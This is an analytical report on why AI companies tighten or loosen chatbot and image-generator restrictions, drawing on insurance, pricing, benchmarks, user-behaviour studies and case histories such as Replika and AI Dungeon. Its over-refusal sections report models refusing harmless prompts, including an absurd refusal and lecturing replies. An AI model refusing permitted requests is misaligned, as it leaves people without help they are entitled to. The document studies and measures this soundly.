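An insurance exclusion leaves a company to pay for accidents itself, which gives it more reason to prevent them. But Verisk's definition includes both strict and permissive chatbots, so a company cannot get its cover back by adding restrictions. An insurer that assessed each product could offer cover in return for restrictions. The start-up Testudo plans to sell AI cover, according to S&P Global, but it is too early to tell whether it will charge less for a more restricted model.

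The exclusions also affect businesses that buy AI, such as the travel agencies in Tsoy's model. An agency without cover has more reason to choose a chatbot that declines to give legal advice, or to require this in its purchasing rules. Businesses rarely publish why they reject a supplier, so this pressure is hard to measure.

A large company can press an AI seller to remove content in order to protect the company's own brand. In 2025 Disney demanded that Character.AI remove all Disney characters, alleging that some of the chatbots were "sexually exploitive" and were damaging Disney's reputation, according to a complaint by the Kentucky Attorney General. The case is only indirect evidence about purchasing rules, because Disney wasn't buying chatbots and was also defending its copyright.

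### Investors and employees

A company that plans to sell shares to the public has particular reason to avoid scandal. In the United States, it must disclose its main legal risks to buyers, and many lawsuits could lower the price they will pay. But investors also pay for growth, so a restriction that slows sales could lower the price too. Character.AI's trouble raising money is evidence that investors dislike legal risk, but the company was already losing a lot of money. Investors might tolerate more legal risk from a profitable company.

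The evidence about employees is weaker. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, he criticised the race to superintelligence rather than the dropping of a restriction. Bot Mutiny reports that many Character.AI employees left because they doubted the company would survive. Companies have reason to fear losing researchers who care about safety, since skilled people are expensive to replace, but it is hard to find a restriction that clearly survived for this reason.

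Employees may also leave because a company is too cautious. According to Nolan's account of the settlement, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left Google in 2021 after it refused to release their chatbot, and they founded Character.AI. Google brought both back in 2024 through a $2.7 billion deal that also licensed some of Character.AI's technology. Google's caution did not keep it out of court either, because the families' lawyers argued that Google was responsible for the technology behind Character.AI.

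### Selling access to what the public cannot have

A restriction can also bring in money directly. Airlines sell cheap tickets that passengers cannot change. Allowing changes would often cost the airline little, but the restriction gives business travellers a reason to buy a more expensive ticket. Economists call this price discrimination, which means charging customers different prices for much the same thing. Trusted access can work similarly.

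Suppose 1,000 ordinary users and 10 security firms would each pay 20 for a chatbot that refuses to help with hacking. Ordinary users would pay nothing extra for hacking help, but each security firm would pay up to 1,000 for a version that provides it. If the company sells that version to everyone for 20, it earns 20,200. If it sells the restricted version to the public for 20 and the full version to vetted firms for 900, it earns 20,000 from the public and 9,000 from the firms, or 29,000 in total. Restricting the public version therefore earns the company 8,800 more, minus the cost of vetting.

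Vetting helps the company find the customers who value the capability most, and the terms of access can forbid them to pass it on. The company can earn more from these customers without charging them a higher price per word. At the same rate, a bank that uses a model to search millions of lines of code for flaws will pay far more than a hobbyist.

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* concludes that selective access lets both companies keep dangerous hacking abilities away from the public and still make money from them as they consider selling shares. It reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for its restricted Mythos Preview model, and that OpenAI gave vetted security specialists a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer safeguards.

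This business model has two weaknesses as a safeguard. First, if a rival offers the same capability to anyone for 20, the security firms will buy it there and the extra profit will disappear. Trusted access is therefore most profitable while a company is ahead, or while all its close rivals also withhold the capability. Second, the seller earns more with each applicant it approves. In the example, lowering the standard to admit another ten firms brings in up to 9,000 more. The capability could spread to more and more approved customers while the public product stays just as restricted. Anthropic had already expanded access to more than 200 companies and governments by the time it released Fable 5.

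### Rare and diffuse harms

Most of these pressures work only if someone notices a harm and traces it to a product. Garcia could point to her son's conversations with one company's chatbot, and a payment processor can look at the pictures on a website. But if a criminal uses several chatbots and a search engine to plan a poisoning, the victims may never learn that AI was involved.

Character.AI ended open-ended chats for minors, whose injuries had led to lawsuits, but kept them for adults. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, welcomed the change but objected that it kept design features that make adults emotionally dependent too. Active users spent an average of about two hours a day on the app, according to the chief executive's declaration, though it is unclear whether this was before or after the change. Any harm from this use may be spread thinly over many people, few of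 whom would have a strong case in court, and the company earns advertising revenue from the time they spend.

Very large disasters create a different problem, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $1 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the company's expected loss is at most $1 million. If a restriction would prevent the disaster but cost $5 million a year in sales, the company is financially better off dropping it. Even much smaller claims can exceed what a failed company has left. The winning bids for Character.AI's assets total about $52 million, and it has more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

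The risk of a rare harm can cost a company money before any harm occurs, as it did when the June 2026 order led Anthropic to suspend two models. A company that expects such orders has a financial reason to keep its cyber restrictions even if the chance of a disaster is tiny. Trusted access gives it another reason, since vetted customers can pay for a capability withheld from other users whether or not anyone misuses it.

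This reply is fairly convincing for hacking, where governments are watching and security firms want to buy access. It may also hold for some biology, because drug companies are potential customers. It is much less convincing for emotional dependence in adults, because there is no obvious market for vetted access. Even there, pressure on companies may be growing. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general urged more than a dozen technology companies to strengthen safeguards against flattery and delusional answers. Some companies with chatbots have since changed their policies to prepare for possible investigations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). But this pressure comes from governments and might fade if their priorities change.

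## The case that most loosening corrects restrictions set too tight

On a third view, companies mostly loosen restrictions because they set them too tight in the first place. OpenAI gives an example in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), its announcement of a new ChatGPT model. A user asks for help with trajectory calculations for very long-distance archery. The older model, GPT-5.2 Instant, first says it cannot help anyone hit a real target, then offers to work with made-up numbers and asks whether the question is about a game or real archery. The new model asks for the weight of the arrow and starts on the physics.

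People who hold this view make two arguments. The first is an engineering argument that the system blocks requests its own maker considers harmless, so removing the block doesn't make the system less safe. The second is that respecting adults means leaving them free to read, write and ask about things that a company finds distasteful. Measuring error rates can help test the first argument but can't settle the second, because the second concerns which requests should count as harmful at all.

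### Why rare harms produce many false alarms

Suppose, using invented numbers, that people ask a chatbot 1,000,000 biology questions, of which 100 are harmful. A safety classifier catches 99 of the harmful questions and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, or about 50,000. Because harmful questions are so rare, the classifier stops about 505 harmless questions for each harmful one, even though its error rates are low.

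Suppose the company cuts false positives by 85%, about as much as Anthropic cut biology fallbacks for Fable 5. It could use a classifier that better distinguishes the two groups, or one that is also more permissive.

| | Original classifier | Better classifier | More permissive classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions stopped | 99 | 99 | 90 |
| Harmful questions let through | 1 | 1 | 10 |
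| Harmless questions flagged | 49,995 | 7,499 | 7,499 |
| Harmless questions flagged per harmful one stopped | 505 | 76 | 83 |

The company could truthfully announce 85% fewer false positives in both cases. Even the ratio in the last row is nearly the same, yet the more permissive classifier lets through ten times as many harmful questions. A fall in false positives therefore does not by itself show that a change was harmless.

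The more permissive classifier could still be an improvement. It spares about 42,500 people a wrongful block and lets through nine more harmful questions, or one for every 4,700 people spared. If a wrongful block costs a user $1 in lost time, the change is worthwhile when an extra harmful answer does less than $4,700 of damage on average. Help with a prank would probably do less damage than that. Help with a pathogen might do more, since even a one-in-a-million chance of a $10 billion outbreak amounts to $10,000 in expected damage. The case for loosening is therefore much stronger for mild harms than for catastrophic ones, even if the classifier's error rates are identical.

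### Measuring over-refusal

Researchers usually measure over-refusal by giving a model harmless prompts that look dangerous and counting how many it refuses. For example, a prompt might ask how to kill a frozen computer program. XSTest, an early collection, pairs safe prompts with unsafe ones of similar structure. OR-Bench contains borderline prompts that superficially resemble dangerous instructions.

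*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) used these and two other collections to test 21 open-weight models, mostly small ones from 2025 or earlier. On OR-Bench, Meta's Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of harmless prompts and answered 0.30% of harmful ones unsafely. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B did better on both measures (0.80% and 0.16%), and the Indian model Airavata-7B did worse on both (40.70% and 11.70%). Some refusals were absurd, such as when Llama-3-8B declined to respond to a user who wrote about being proud to be Jewish, in case its response was discriminatory.

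Across all 21 models, the two rates had almost no correlation (r = −0.032). This supports the engineering argument, because it means a model can refuse very little and still be hard to misuse. But it doesn't measure what happens when a company loosens one model. Airavata and Qwen differ in overall quality, and such differences could hide a trade-off that each developer faces.

Newer models show more sign of a trade-off. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested six of them in August 2026. Each model received each prompt once, and a reply counted as a refusal only if two AI judges from other companies agreed. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each model itself refused. The prompts in the first three collections are harmless, and those in HarmBench are harmful.

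| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 15.7 | 59.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 32.8 | 45.2 | 98.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8 | 9.9 | 26.3 | 71.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8 | 25.9 | 36.7 | 94.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 19.3 | 27.1 | 91.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 7.0 | 15.2 | 82.2 |

XSTest has become too easy to be useful for comparing models, perhaps because developers have fixed the crude mistakes it tests for or trained on its published prompts. Over-refusal is still common on FalseReject, a newer and harder collection. But FalseReject's prompts are unusually likely to cause over-refusal, so its rates are weak evidence of how often models over-refuse in ordinary use.

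The models that refused more harmless prompts also tended to refuse more harmful ones. Haiku 4.5 had the highest refusal rates on both FalseReject and HarmBench. Six models are too few to prove much, but one would expect this pattern if developers of similar skill were choosing different points on the same trade-off.

Opus 5 looks lax on HarmBench only because the table leaves out Anthropic's separate classifier, which blocked another 34.6% of those prompts. On OR-Bench-Hard, the classifier blocked 17.4% of prompts and the model refused a further 6.2%, so the classifier accounted for almost three-quarters of the prompts that were blocked or refused. A company could therefore loosen the model and tighten the classifier, and a test of the model alone would show a large improvement even if users were no better off.

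Counting refusals also hides differences of degree. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a five-point scale on which a direct answer scores 1, a partial or hedged answer 2, and a plain refusal 3. A refusal that dwells on policy scores 4, and one that lectures the user, blocks safe related requests or ends the conversation scores 5. GPT-5.2 Instant's reply about archery would probably score 2, so a yes-or-no count might miss what users complained about.

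New kinds of AI product seem to repeat the over-refusal of early ones. In tests of models that process speech and other sounds, *AOR-Bench* (2026) found that Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of harmless queries and MiMo-V2-Omni 45.4%. Over-refusal fell in every model when the researchers added a written description of the background, which suggests that the models were missing context that showed the queries were harmless.

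### OpenAI's turn to intellectual freedom

OpenAI made the argument about respect for adults company policy in February 2025, when it revised its Model Spec, a public document that sets out how its models should behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) endorsed "intellectual freedom", meaning that people should be able to explore, debate and create with AI "without arbitrary restrictions". OpenAI's models could discuss any idea as long as they weren't causing significant harm.

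The new rules told models never to avoid a topic solely because it is sensitive or controversial. OpenAI reasoned that refusing to discuss a divisive subject is a way of taking sides. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a model should explain what happened at Tiananmen Square, and it should argue that Stalin was a good leader if a user asks it to. It should also generally assume good intentions. If someone asks for the volume of a spherical bomb, the model should do the calculation, but it should refuse if the person has said they want to build the bomb. A person with bad intentions can leave them unstated, though the formula in this case is in school textbooks.

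OpenAI kept firm limits on bomb-making instructions, private information and praise for violent extremism. It also kept its ban on erotica and extreme gore outside contexts such as medicine or news, but said many users wanted a "grown-up mode" and that it was exploring one. The revision therefore relaxed rules about opinions and discussion much more than rules about dangerous instructions.

Later changes affected how models should refuse as well as when. Through its April 2025 edition, OpenAI called for "refusal or extra caution" for some categories of request. In the October edition, it changed this to "refusal or safe completion". A safe completion is an answer that stays within the company's safety policies, so a model can help with the harmless part of a request instead of rejecting all of it.

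*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) attributes most revisions to public feedback, problems found internally, changes in OpenAI's safety policies, and new products or capabilities. It does not list rivals among the causes. But in the 2025 Spec, OpenAI gives wide latitude to developers, the customers who build their own apps on its models, trusting that those who restrict their users too much "will be less competitive in an open market". OpenAI presumably expects that excessive restrictions would make it less competitive too.

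### Two releases with fewer refusals

OpenAI said that GPT-5.3 Instant, released in March 2026, significantly reduced unnecessary refusals, and it gave user feedback as the reason. The change looks like a pure correction in the archery example, but the safety test results were mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the model did worse than both of its predecessors at avoiding disallowed sexual content and worse than GPT-5.2 Instant on self-harm, though its average score fell between those of the two predecessors.

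OpenAI had also tested the model with real users and saw no rise in undesirable answers about self-harm, a disparity it said it would investigate. For sexual content, it relied on safeguards outside the model. The new model differs from the old one in many ways, so the drop in refusals may not have caused the worse scores. Still, on the published evidence, the release was at best a partial correction, and anyone who read only the announcement would have gotten a more favorable picture.

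GPT-6 Astra, released that September, is a better example for this view. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5, and was also less likely to refuse harmless ones or add judgmental caveats.

The test used difficult conversations based on real use, many chosen because earlier models had handled them badly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company ran the test without the product's outer safeguards and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The result is good evidence that better training can reduce both errors at once, but weaker evidence about what users of the finished product experience.

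Astra's restrictions also vary more between users. OpenAI trained the model to apply stricter limits to users who appear to be under 18, for example on romantic roleplay and eating disorders, and to be more cautious with users flagged as high-risk. A company that can distinguish these groups has less reason to impose the strictest limit on everyone.

### How to tell correction from erosion

A company that was giving in to a rival would also call the change a correction. But competition can lead to real corrections, as when a company repairs a neglected classifier because a rival's product is better. So evidence about why a company acted cannot establish whether protection fell, and answering that question requires data on how often the system blocks harmless requests and how often it allows harmful ones.

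The most useful data would be the shares of harmless requests blocked and harmful requests answered across the whole product, before and after the change. The prompts and the written policy would have to stay the same. OpenAI counts an answer as safe if its own policies allow it, so relaxing a policy could raise the safety score even if the model's answers didn't change. Comparing Astra with older models on one test avoids this problem. It remains when comparing scores from different years, and OpenAI itself warns against comparing scores across system cards.

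The company could also set the old classifier to flag as few harmless requests as the new one, then compare how many harmful requests each catches. In the biology example, both would flag 0.75% of harmless questions. If the old classifier caught 90 of the 100 harmful questions and the new one caught 99, the technology improved, but if both caught 90, the company only moved the threshold.

Even an honest company will usually know more about its false positives than about the harm it misses, because blocked users complain, while a harmful request that gets through looks like any other successful conversation. Small losses of protection are also hard to detect. If the catch rate fell from 99% to 97%, three times as many harmful requests would get through, but a test with 100 harmful prompts would show only about three misses instead of one, a difference that could easily be chance. Detecting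 the change reliably would take roughly 760 harmful prompts for each version. Judges can differ too. Al Hasan and Biswas found that their two AI judges gave similar results on over-refusal but disagreed substantially about which answers were harmful.

The direction of changes over several years can also help show whether a company is correcting errors. A company that is only fixing errors should sometimes find that a limit was too loose and tighten it. Its early changes may still mostly loosen limits if it deliberately started out strict, as Anthropic did with biology. But if a company keeps loosening long after launch, and tightens only after a lawsuit or a government order, correction becomes a less convincing explanation. OpenAI's stricter limits for teenagers fit either explanation, because the company was correcting a real weakness while facing a lawsuit over a teenager's death.

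## Do customers leave products that restrict them?

In the two-firm game, a company that drops a restriction alone takes 15 of its rival's 50 in earnings. The 15 is made up, and the disagreement about voluntary restrictions depends heavily on the real figure. Few companies can afford to keep a restriction for long if many customers leave when a product refuses them, but if customers complain and stay, even a modest risk of lawsuits could be enough to keep it in place.

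The most useful data would be on cancellations by customers who have had a request refused. Companies rarely publish this data, so outside researchers have mostly used votes, chat logs, traffic figures and forum posts.

### Votes in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one or declare a tie. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 of these comparisons, each based on a single prompt. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand and used them to train a classifier that sorted the rest. The classifier separated ethical refusals, in which the model refuses on ethical grounds, from technical ones, in which the model lacks something it needs, such as live data. The table gives the results in percent.

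| Type of answer | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36 | 33 | 31 | – |
| Answer with an ethical caveat | 38 | 34 | 28 | 27 |
| Technical refusal | 16 | 46 | 39 | 13 |
| Ethical refusal | 8 | 51 | 41 | 4 |

Voters disliked ethical refusals more than technical ones, although neither gave them what they had asked for. Many of the ethical refusals were probably over-refusals, since OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag 70% of the prompts that led to them, including jokes and questions about cheating in video games. But ethical refusals won only 11% of the time even when the tool had flagged the prompt, compared with 7% when it had not. Correcting over-refusal would therefore remove only part of their disadvantage with voters.

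Companies that use AI models to grade their chatbots may underestimate this dislike. Pasch's follow-up paper, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (2025), found that AI judges rated ethical refusals significantly more favourably than human users did.

Voting against a refusal on Arena is very different from cancelling a subscription. Arena voters pay nothing and see another chatbot's answer next to the refusal. A paying customer rarely knows how a rival would have answered, and chooses a product for all its uses rather than for one reply. Arena's visitors also choose to spend time comparing chatbots, so they may not resemble ordinary customers.

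*User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) uses Arena votes to estimate how refusals affect chatbots' market shares. In its model, users decide whether to make a risky request and which chatbot to use. Closed models give better answers and have larger shares, but they refuse more, which lets weaker open models compete for risky requests. If every model had the same refusal policy, the closed models could gain more of the market. Strict limits therefore reduce closed models' shares in this model but leave them in the lead. These shares come from votes by users who weren't paying, not from sales.

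### What people do after a refusal

Chat logs are closer to real use. Chatbots generate text partly at random, so a model may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer it in another. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used this variation to estimate how much a refusal changed the chance that the user would write again, comparing many near-identical prompts and adjusting for the remaining differences. In one pair, two people asked the open model Vicuna for the same violent gangster's speech. The person it refused left, and the person it answered sent another message.

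The logs covered 15 models, some of them in more than one set of conversations. Of the 13 sets with enough data, seven showed a clear drop of 3 to 17 percentage points in users' likelihood of continuing after a refusal, and six showed no clear effect. A simple comparison can greatly exaggerate the effect of refusals, because people who send risky prompts tend to leave early whatever the answer. For the model Koala, users who were refused were 21 points less likely to continue, but the gap shrank to a statistically uncertain 3 points after adjustment.

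Ethical refusals made up 2.7% of the answers in Pasch's data. If each one lowered the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points, refusals would cut short only about 0.1% to 0.5% of all conversations. This is a rough average, and losses could still be large among people who mainly want what the product refuses.

Ending a chat is also a poor measure of leaving a product, because the user may return an hour later. Sending another message isn't always a good sign either. In one set of GPT-3.5 conversations, 78% of the non-empty messages after a refusal repeated or escalated the request. Kireyev warns that the users were disproportionately enthusiasts and testers, so the estimates may not apply to consumer products.

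A seller may lose fewer customers if its product refuses more gracefully. On a November 2023 version of GPT-4, short refusals lowered the chance that a user would send another message by 16.6 percentage points, and long ones lowered it by 9.6. The user study *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found that people reacted worst to flat refusals and least negatively to answers that helped with part of the request. The type of response explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found the chatbot's behaviour, while the user's intent explained almost none. OpenAI's safe completions may therefore help it keep some customers without lifting the restriction.

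### Role-play on open models

Customers who want fewer limits can also use open-weight models. OpenRouter passes its users' requests to hundreds of models from different companies, so it can see which ones they choose. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of this traffic. OpenRouter produced the study with Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenRouter, and both have an interest in showing that customers use many different models.

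In late 2025, open models handled about a third of all tokens on OpenRouter. Role-play, a category that includes games, interactive fiction and adult content, made up about 52% of open models' traffic. Closed models' share of role-play tokens fell from around 70% in May 2025 to 42% by late in the year. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that open models appeal to role-play users partly because these models' content filters are weaker.

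The data cannot confirm this explanation. The researchers never saw the prompts, only labels that an automated classifier had given to about 0.25% of them, so they could not tell whether anyone had switched after a refusal. Users may also have switched because open models are often cheaper and easier to customise. Closed models seem unlikely to have lost role-play users because their rules became stricter, since OpenAI had relaxed its rules on sensitive topics that February. Better open models are a more plausible cause. If so, a restriction that lost a seller few customers while its model was far ahead may lose it more as rivals catch up.

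Programming grew from about 11% of all tokens on OpenRouter in early 2025 to more than 50% late in the year, and closed models kept most of that work. Anthropic received over 60% of the spending on programming for most of the period. A company can therefore lose much of the role-play market and still do very well. OpenRouter's data leaves out people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly, so it gives an incomplete picture of the wider market.

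### AI Dungeon's filter

AI Dungeon is a text game in which an AI continues the story a player types. Its developer, Latitude, launched it in late 2019 and had over a million players within six weeks, according to Utah Business. Some players used it to write erotic fiction. One said the game became more creative with explicit themes after Latitude adopted a stronger OpenAI model in July 2020, according to a WIRED report reproduced by the AI Incident Database.

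In April 2021 Latitude added a filter against sexual content involving children. OpenAI, its only supplier of language models, had banned such content. According to AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, Latitude agreed with the ban but had very little time to build a filter. The alternative was to use OpenAI's own filters, which would also have blocked topics such as sex and fantasy violence. Latitude feared being shut down, so it rushed out a simple filter.

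The game's rating on Google Play, once as high as 4.8, fell to 2.6. Players had other complaints besides the ban. One that TechSpot reproduced alleged "massive privacy violations" and called the filter "completely broken". Some players moved to NovelAI, a new subscription service for writing fiction with AI, or to KoboldAI, which people can run on their own computers. People on forums claimed that most players had left, but they based this on impressions rather than subscriber counts.

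The fan wiki TV Tropes reports that Latitude mostly removed the filter in October 2021. AI Dungeon survived and later came out on the games store Steam. Allen's *AI Dungeon Steam Release Prompts Community Backlash* reports that players protested again at that release, this time about the price.

The case suggests that customers may switch quickly when a limit affects their main reason for using a product and a close substitute is available. It is weaker evidence about well-made restrictions, because a filter that blocked only the banned content might have driven away far fewer players.

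### Replika's removal of erotic role-play

Replika is an app that offers an AI friend or romantic partner. On 3 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. Luka, the company behind Replika, strengthened its age checks and removed erotic role-play for users worldwide, although the order covered only Italy. Erotic role-play had been part of a $19.99-a-month subscription. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that roughly half of users were in romantic relationships with their Replikas.

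On 24 March, seven weeks after the order, Luka let people who had joined before February restore their old Replikas, including erotic role-play. The restriction stayed in place for newer users.

De Freitas and colleagues studied 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. After the removal, negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, and positive ones from 24 to 60. Posts containing the word "refund" rose from 3 to 321, and posts mentioning mental health problems from 4 to 63. The researchers found no similar shift towards negative posts at the same time of year in 2022 or after another Replika update in June 2023.

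These figures are good evidence that customers were angry but weak evidence that they left. Even if a different person wrote each of the 321 refund posts, those people would be only about one in 7,800 of Replika's 2.5 million active users. Many more people may have wanted refunds without posting about it, but the study has no data on cancellations. Some customers also had little to gain by leaving, because they had already paid $299.99 for a lifetime subscription.

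Luka's partial reversal suggests it was worried about losing customers. But it also had reason to worry about their safety, because Reddit moderators had started posting links to suicide-prevention hotlines.

Users may have been reacting more to the loss of a familiar companion than to the limit itself. In an experiment, De Freitas and colleagues asked users of companion apps to imagine an update. On a 100-point scale, mourning averaged 8 if nothing changed, 51 if the companion became cold, and 39 if it became cold but users could restore the old version. In another experiment, the update made the companion more capable but also let it love hundreds of other users at once. Mourning averaged 40, compared with 14 for no change. A later study of 54,861 online posts and seven surveys found that negative posts and wishes to restore the old version also increased after the launch of GPT-5, according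 to *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026). A company may therefore lose fewer customers by launching a product with a limit than by adding the limit after people have grown attached.

Some Replika users wanted stricter limits. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) describes complaints about unwanted sexual advances, including some from users who had told the chatbot they were minors. Others felt Replika was using sexual content to push them into buying the premium plan. Limiting such content could keep these customers but drive others away.

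### Restricted products that grew

Character.AI's revenue still grew after it restricted minors, but Anthropic is a more important example because it sells mainly to businesses. PitchBook (2026) estimated in June that businesses provided 80% of Anthropic's revenue and that its net revenue retention was about 140%, meaning that the customers it had a year earlier were now spending about 40% more in total, even though some had left. Corporate customers worried mainly about cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026).

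Anthropic's strength in coding probably explains much of this growth. The estimate also came too early to capture the full reaction to Fable 5's blocks, which drew many complaints. So the figures suggest that businesses will tolerate some restrictions, but not that they want them. Public examples of business buyers asking for a stricter model are scarce. Downloads of the Claude app rose after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over restrictions, but the publicity alone could have caused the rise.

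Consumer data also give little sign that strict products lose customers. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,999 US users. About 34% of Claude's users had a paid plan, compared with 32% for ChatGPT and 18% for Gemini. Among people who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT on trust, 59% put Claude higher. Grok, which xAI has marketed as less restricted, was the main assistant of only 1.8% of users. These products differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of restrictions.

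The survey also found that about 43% of users relied on different assistants for different tasks, which suggests why a seller might refuse a request without losing the customer. If Claude refuses a request, the user can take it to another chatbot and keep paying for Claude. Sellers therefore lose less revenue from restrictions, but the restrictions may also prevent less misuse.

It is much less clear whether customers would pay extra for safety. Zou asked people to choose between hypothetical plans and estimated that they would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers from reading their conversations, and $2.97 to keep their conversations out of training data. The experiment did not include refusals. Customers may value a limit on help with biological weapons much less than privacy, because privacy protects them and the limit mostly protects other people. The high value people place on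 privacy also makes it harder to blame AI Dungeon's losses on its content rules alone.

### An experiment with paying customers

A seller could answer much of this question by randomly giving some customers a stricter version of a product and others a looser one, then counting how many in each group cancel. Kireyev points out that the company would have to answer risky requests it would otherwise refuse, which raises ethical problems, and that businesses renting a model from another company usually can't change its refusals.

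The model's developer could avoid much of the ethical problem by testing only changes it already plans to make. For example, when Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026, it could have given the new version to a random half of its customers first. If 5% of customers normally cancel each month, a test with about 31,000 customers in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 5.5%. Large chatbot companies have far more customers than that.

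The company would need to track spending as well as cancellations, since customers with several assistants can move work elsewhere without closing an account. It should also analyse new customers separately, because the Replika experiments suggest that people react more strongly when they lose something they are used to. It would also have to repeat the test for different kinds of product, because a limit on erotic role-play might barely affect an office assistant but ruin a companion app.

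Outside researchers could run a smaller version using a bidding method from *PRISM-X* (2026). Participants talk to several assistants and state the most they would pay for a week's access to each. The researchers then pick one assistant at random. Participants who bid at least its cost price can buy access at that price, and the others buy nothing. Participants do best by bidding what each assistant is worth to them, because a lower bid could lose them a good deal and a higher one could make them overpay. If two assistants differed only in one restriction, the difference between the bids would measure how much that restriction changes what people are willing to pay.

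## Does one company's loosening spread? Images and sexual content

In the two-firm game, a company should follow a rival that drops a limit if the gain in customers is worth more than L, its expected losses from harm, lawsuits and lost trust. Image generators and erotica-writing chatbots are good test cases because companies have set very different limits on them and anyone with an account can see when a limit changes.

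### Faces in DALL·E 2

In spring 2022 OpenAI gave a small group of testers access to DALL·E 2, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions, and asked them not to share photorealistic images that included faces. That May, *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) reported that OpenAI had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that testers downloaded or shared, and that human reviewers had confirmed about 30% of those as violations, which is fewer than one per 6,600 images. Jang, who worked at OpenAI, believed the rule on faces had reduced harm and said the company planned to keep it for the current phase.

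OpenAI dropped the rule five weeks later. From 21 June, testers could share realistic faces of people who do not exist, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces*. In an email to testers, quoted in Vice's *DALL-E Is Now Generating Realistic Faces of Fake People*, OpenAI credited two new safeguards. The system now blocked images of all public figures, not only political ones, and users could no longer upload a photo of a face to generate similar ones.

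The start-up Stability AI released a rival model, Stable Diffusion, to the public on 22 August (Willison 2022, *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*). Anyone could download it and run it at home. It came with a permissive licence and a safety classifier whose settings users could "readily" adjust, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*. This release cannot have caused OpenAI's June change, which came two months earlier. The closest public alternative in June was DALL-E Mini, a volunteer project that made much cruder pictures. OpenAI may have known that stronger competitors were coming, but its own low violation figures are a simpler explanation for the change.

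In September OpenAI removed one of the safeguards it had cited in June and again let users upload and edit photos of faces. It said it had made its filters better at rejecting sexual, political and violent content while reducing false alarms, according to PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator DALL-E Now Allows Users to Edit Human Faces* (2022). This time the change came four weeks after Stable Diffusion's release. OpenAI also ended its waiting list that month, which suggests it was competing for users.

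The timing of the September change fits market pressure, but better filters also explain it, and OpenAI had given much the same reason in June, when it had no strong public rival. OpenAI also wasn't visibly short of customers. Its *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) reports that more than 1.5 million people were making over 2 million images a day with DALL·E. Stable Diffusion may have brought the change forward, but there is little evidence that OpenAI would otherwise have kept the limit.

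OpenAI's rule on images of public figures is harder to reconcile with the view that loosening spreads. From August 2022, anyone with a good graphics card could use Stable Diffusion to make a picture of a president. OpenAI did not relax its rule until March 2025, 31 months later.

### Sexual images in Stable Diffusion 2.0

Stability AI soon added a limit of its own, filtering sexual images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, said the aim was to prevent images of child abuse. He argued that either pictures of children or pornography had to be removed from the training data, because a model trained on both can combine them and a company that gives its model away cannot supervise its use. Some users called this censorship. A group called Unstable Diffusion planned to raise money for models without restrictions, according to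 The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*.

Some of the complaints were about things Stability AI had not deliberately restricted, though to users these changes looked just like the deliberate limit on sexual images. Requests for pictures in the style of Greg Rutkowski, a popular game artist, no longer worked, and celebrities had become harder to generate. Mostaque explained that the company had replaced the component that matches words to images. The old component, made by OpenAI, had been trained on many pictures of artists' work and celebrities, and the new one had not.

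Version 2.1 followed on 7 December. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), the filter had removed so many harmless pictures of people that the model drew people poorly. The company said it had "listened to our users" and made the filter less aggressive, though the filter still removed adult content. Customers clearly influenced this change, which made the filter more accurate without restoring the pornography that some people wanted back.

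Version 2.1 can be explained without a rival's move. Stability AI's most awkward competitor was probably its own version 1, which users had already downloaded and could keep using. OpenAI and Midjourney, another maker of image generators, had faced similar accusations of censorship, so Stability AI's limit made it more like its rivals. But Mostaque's stated reason for the limit concerned child abuse rather than what other companies did.

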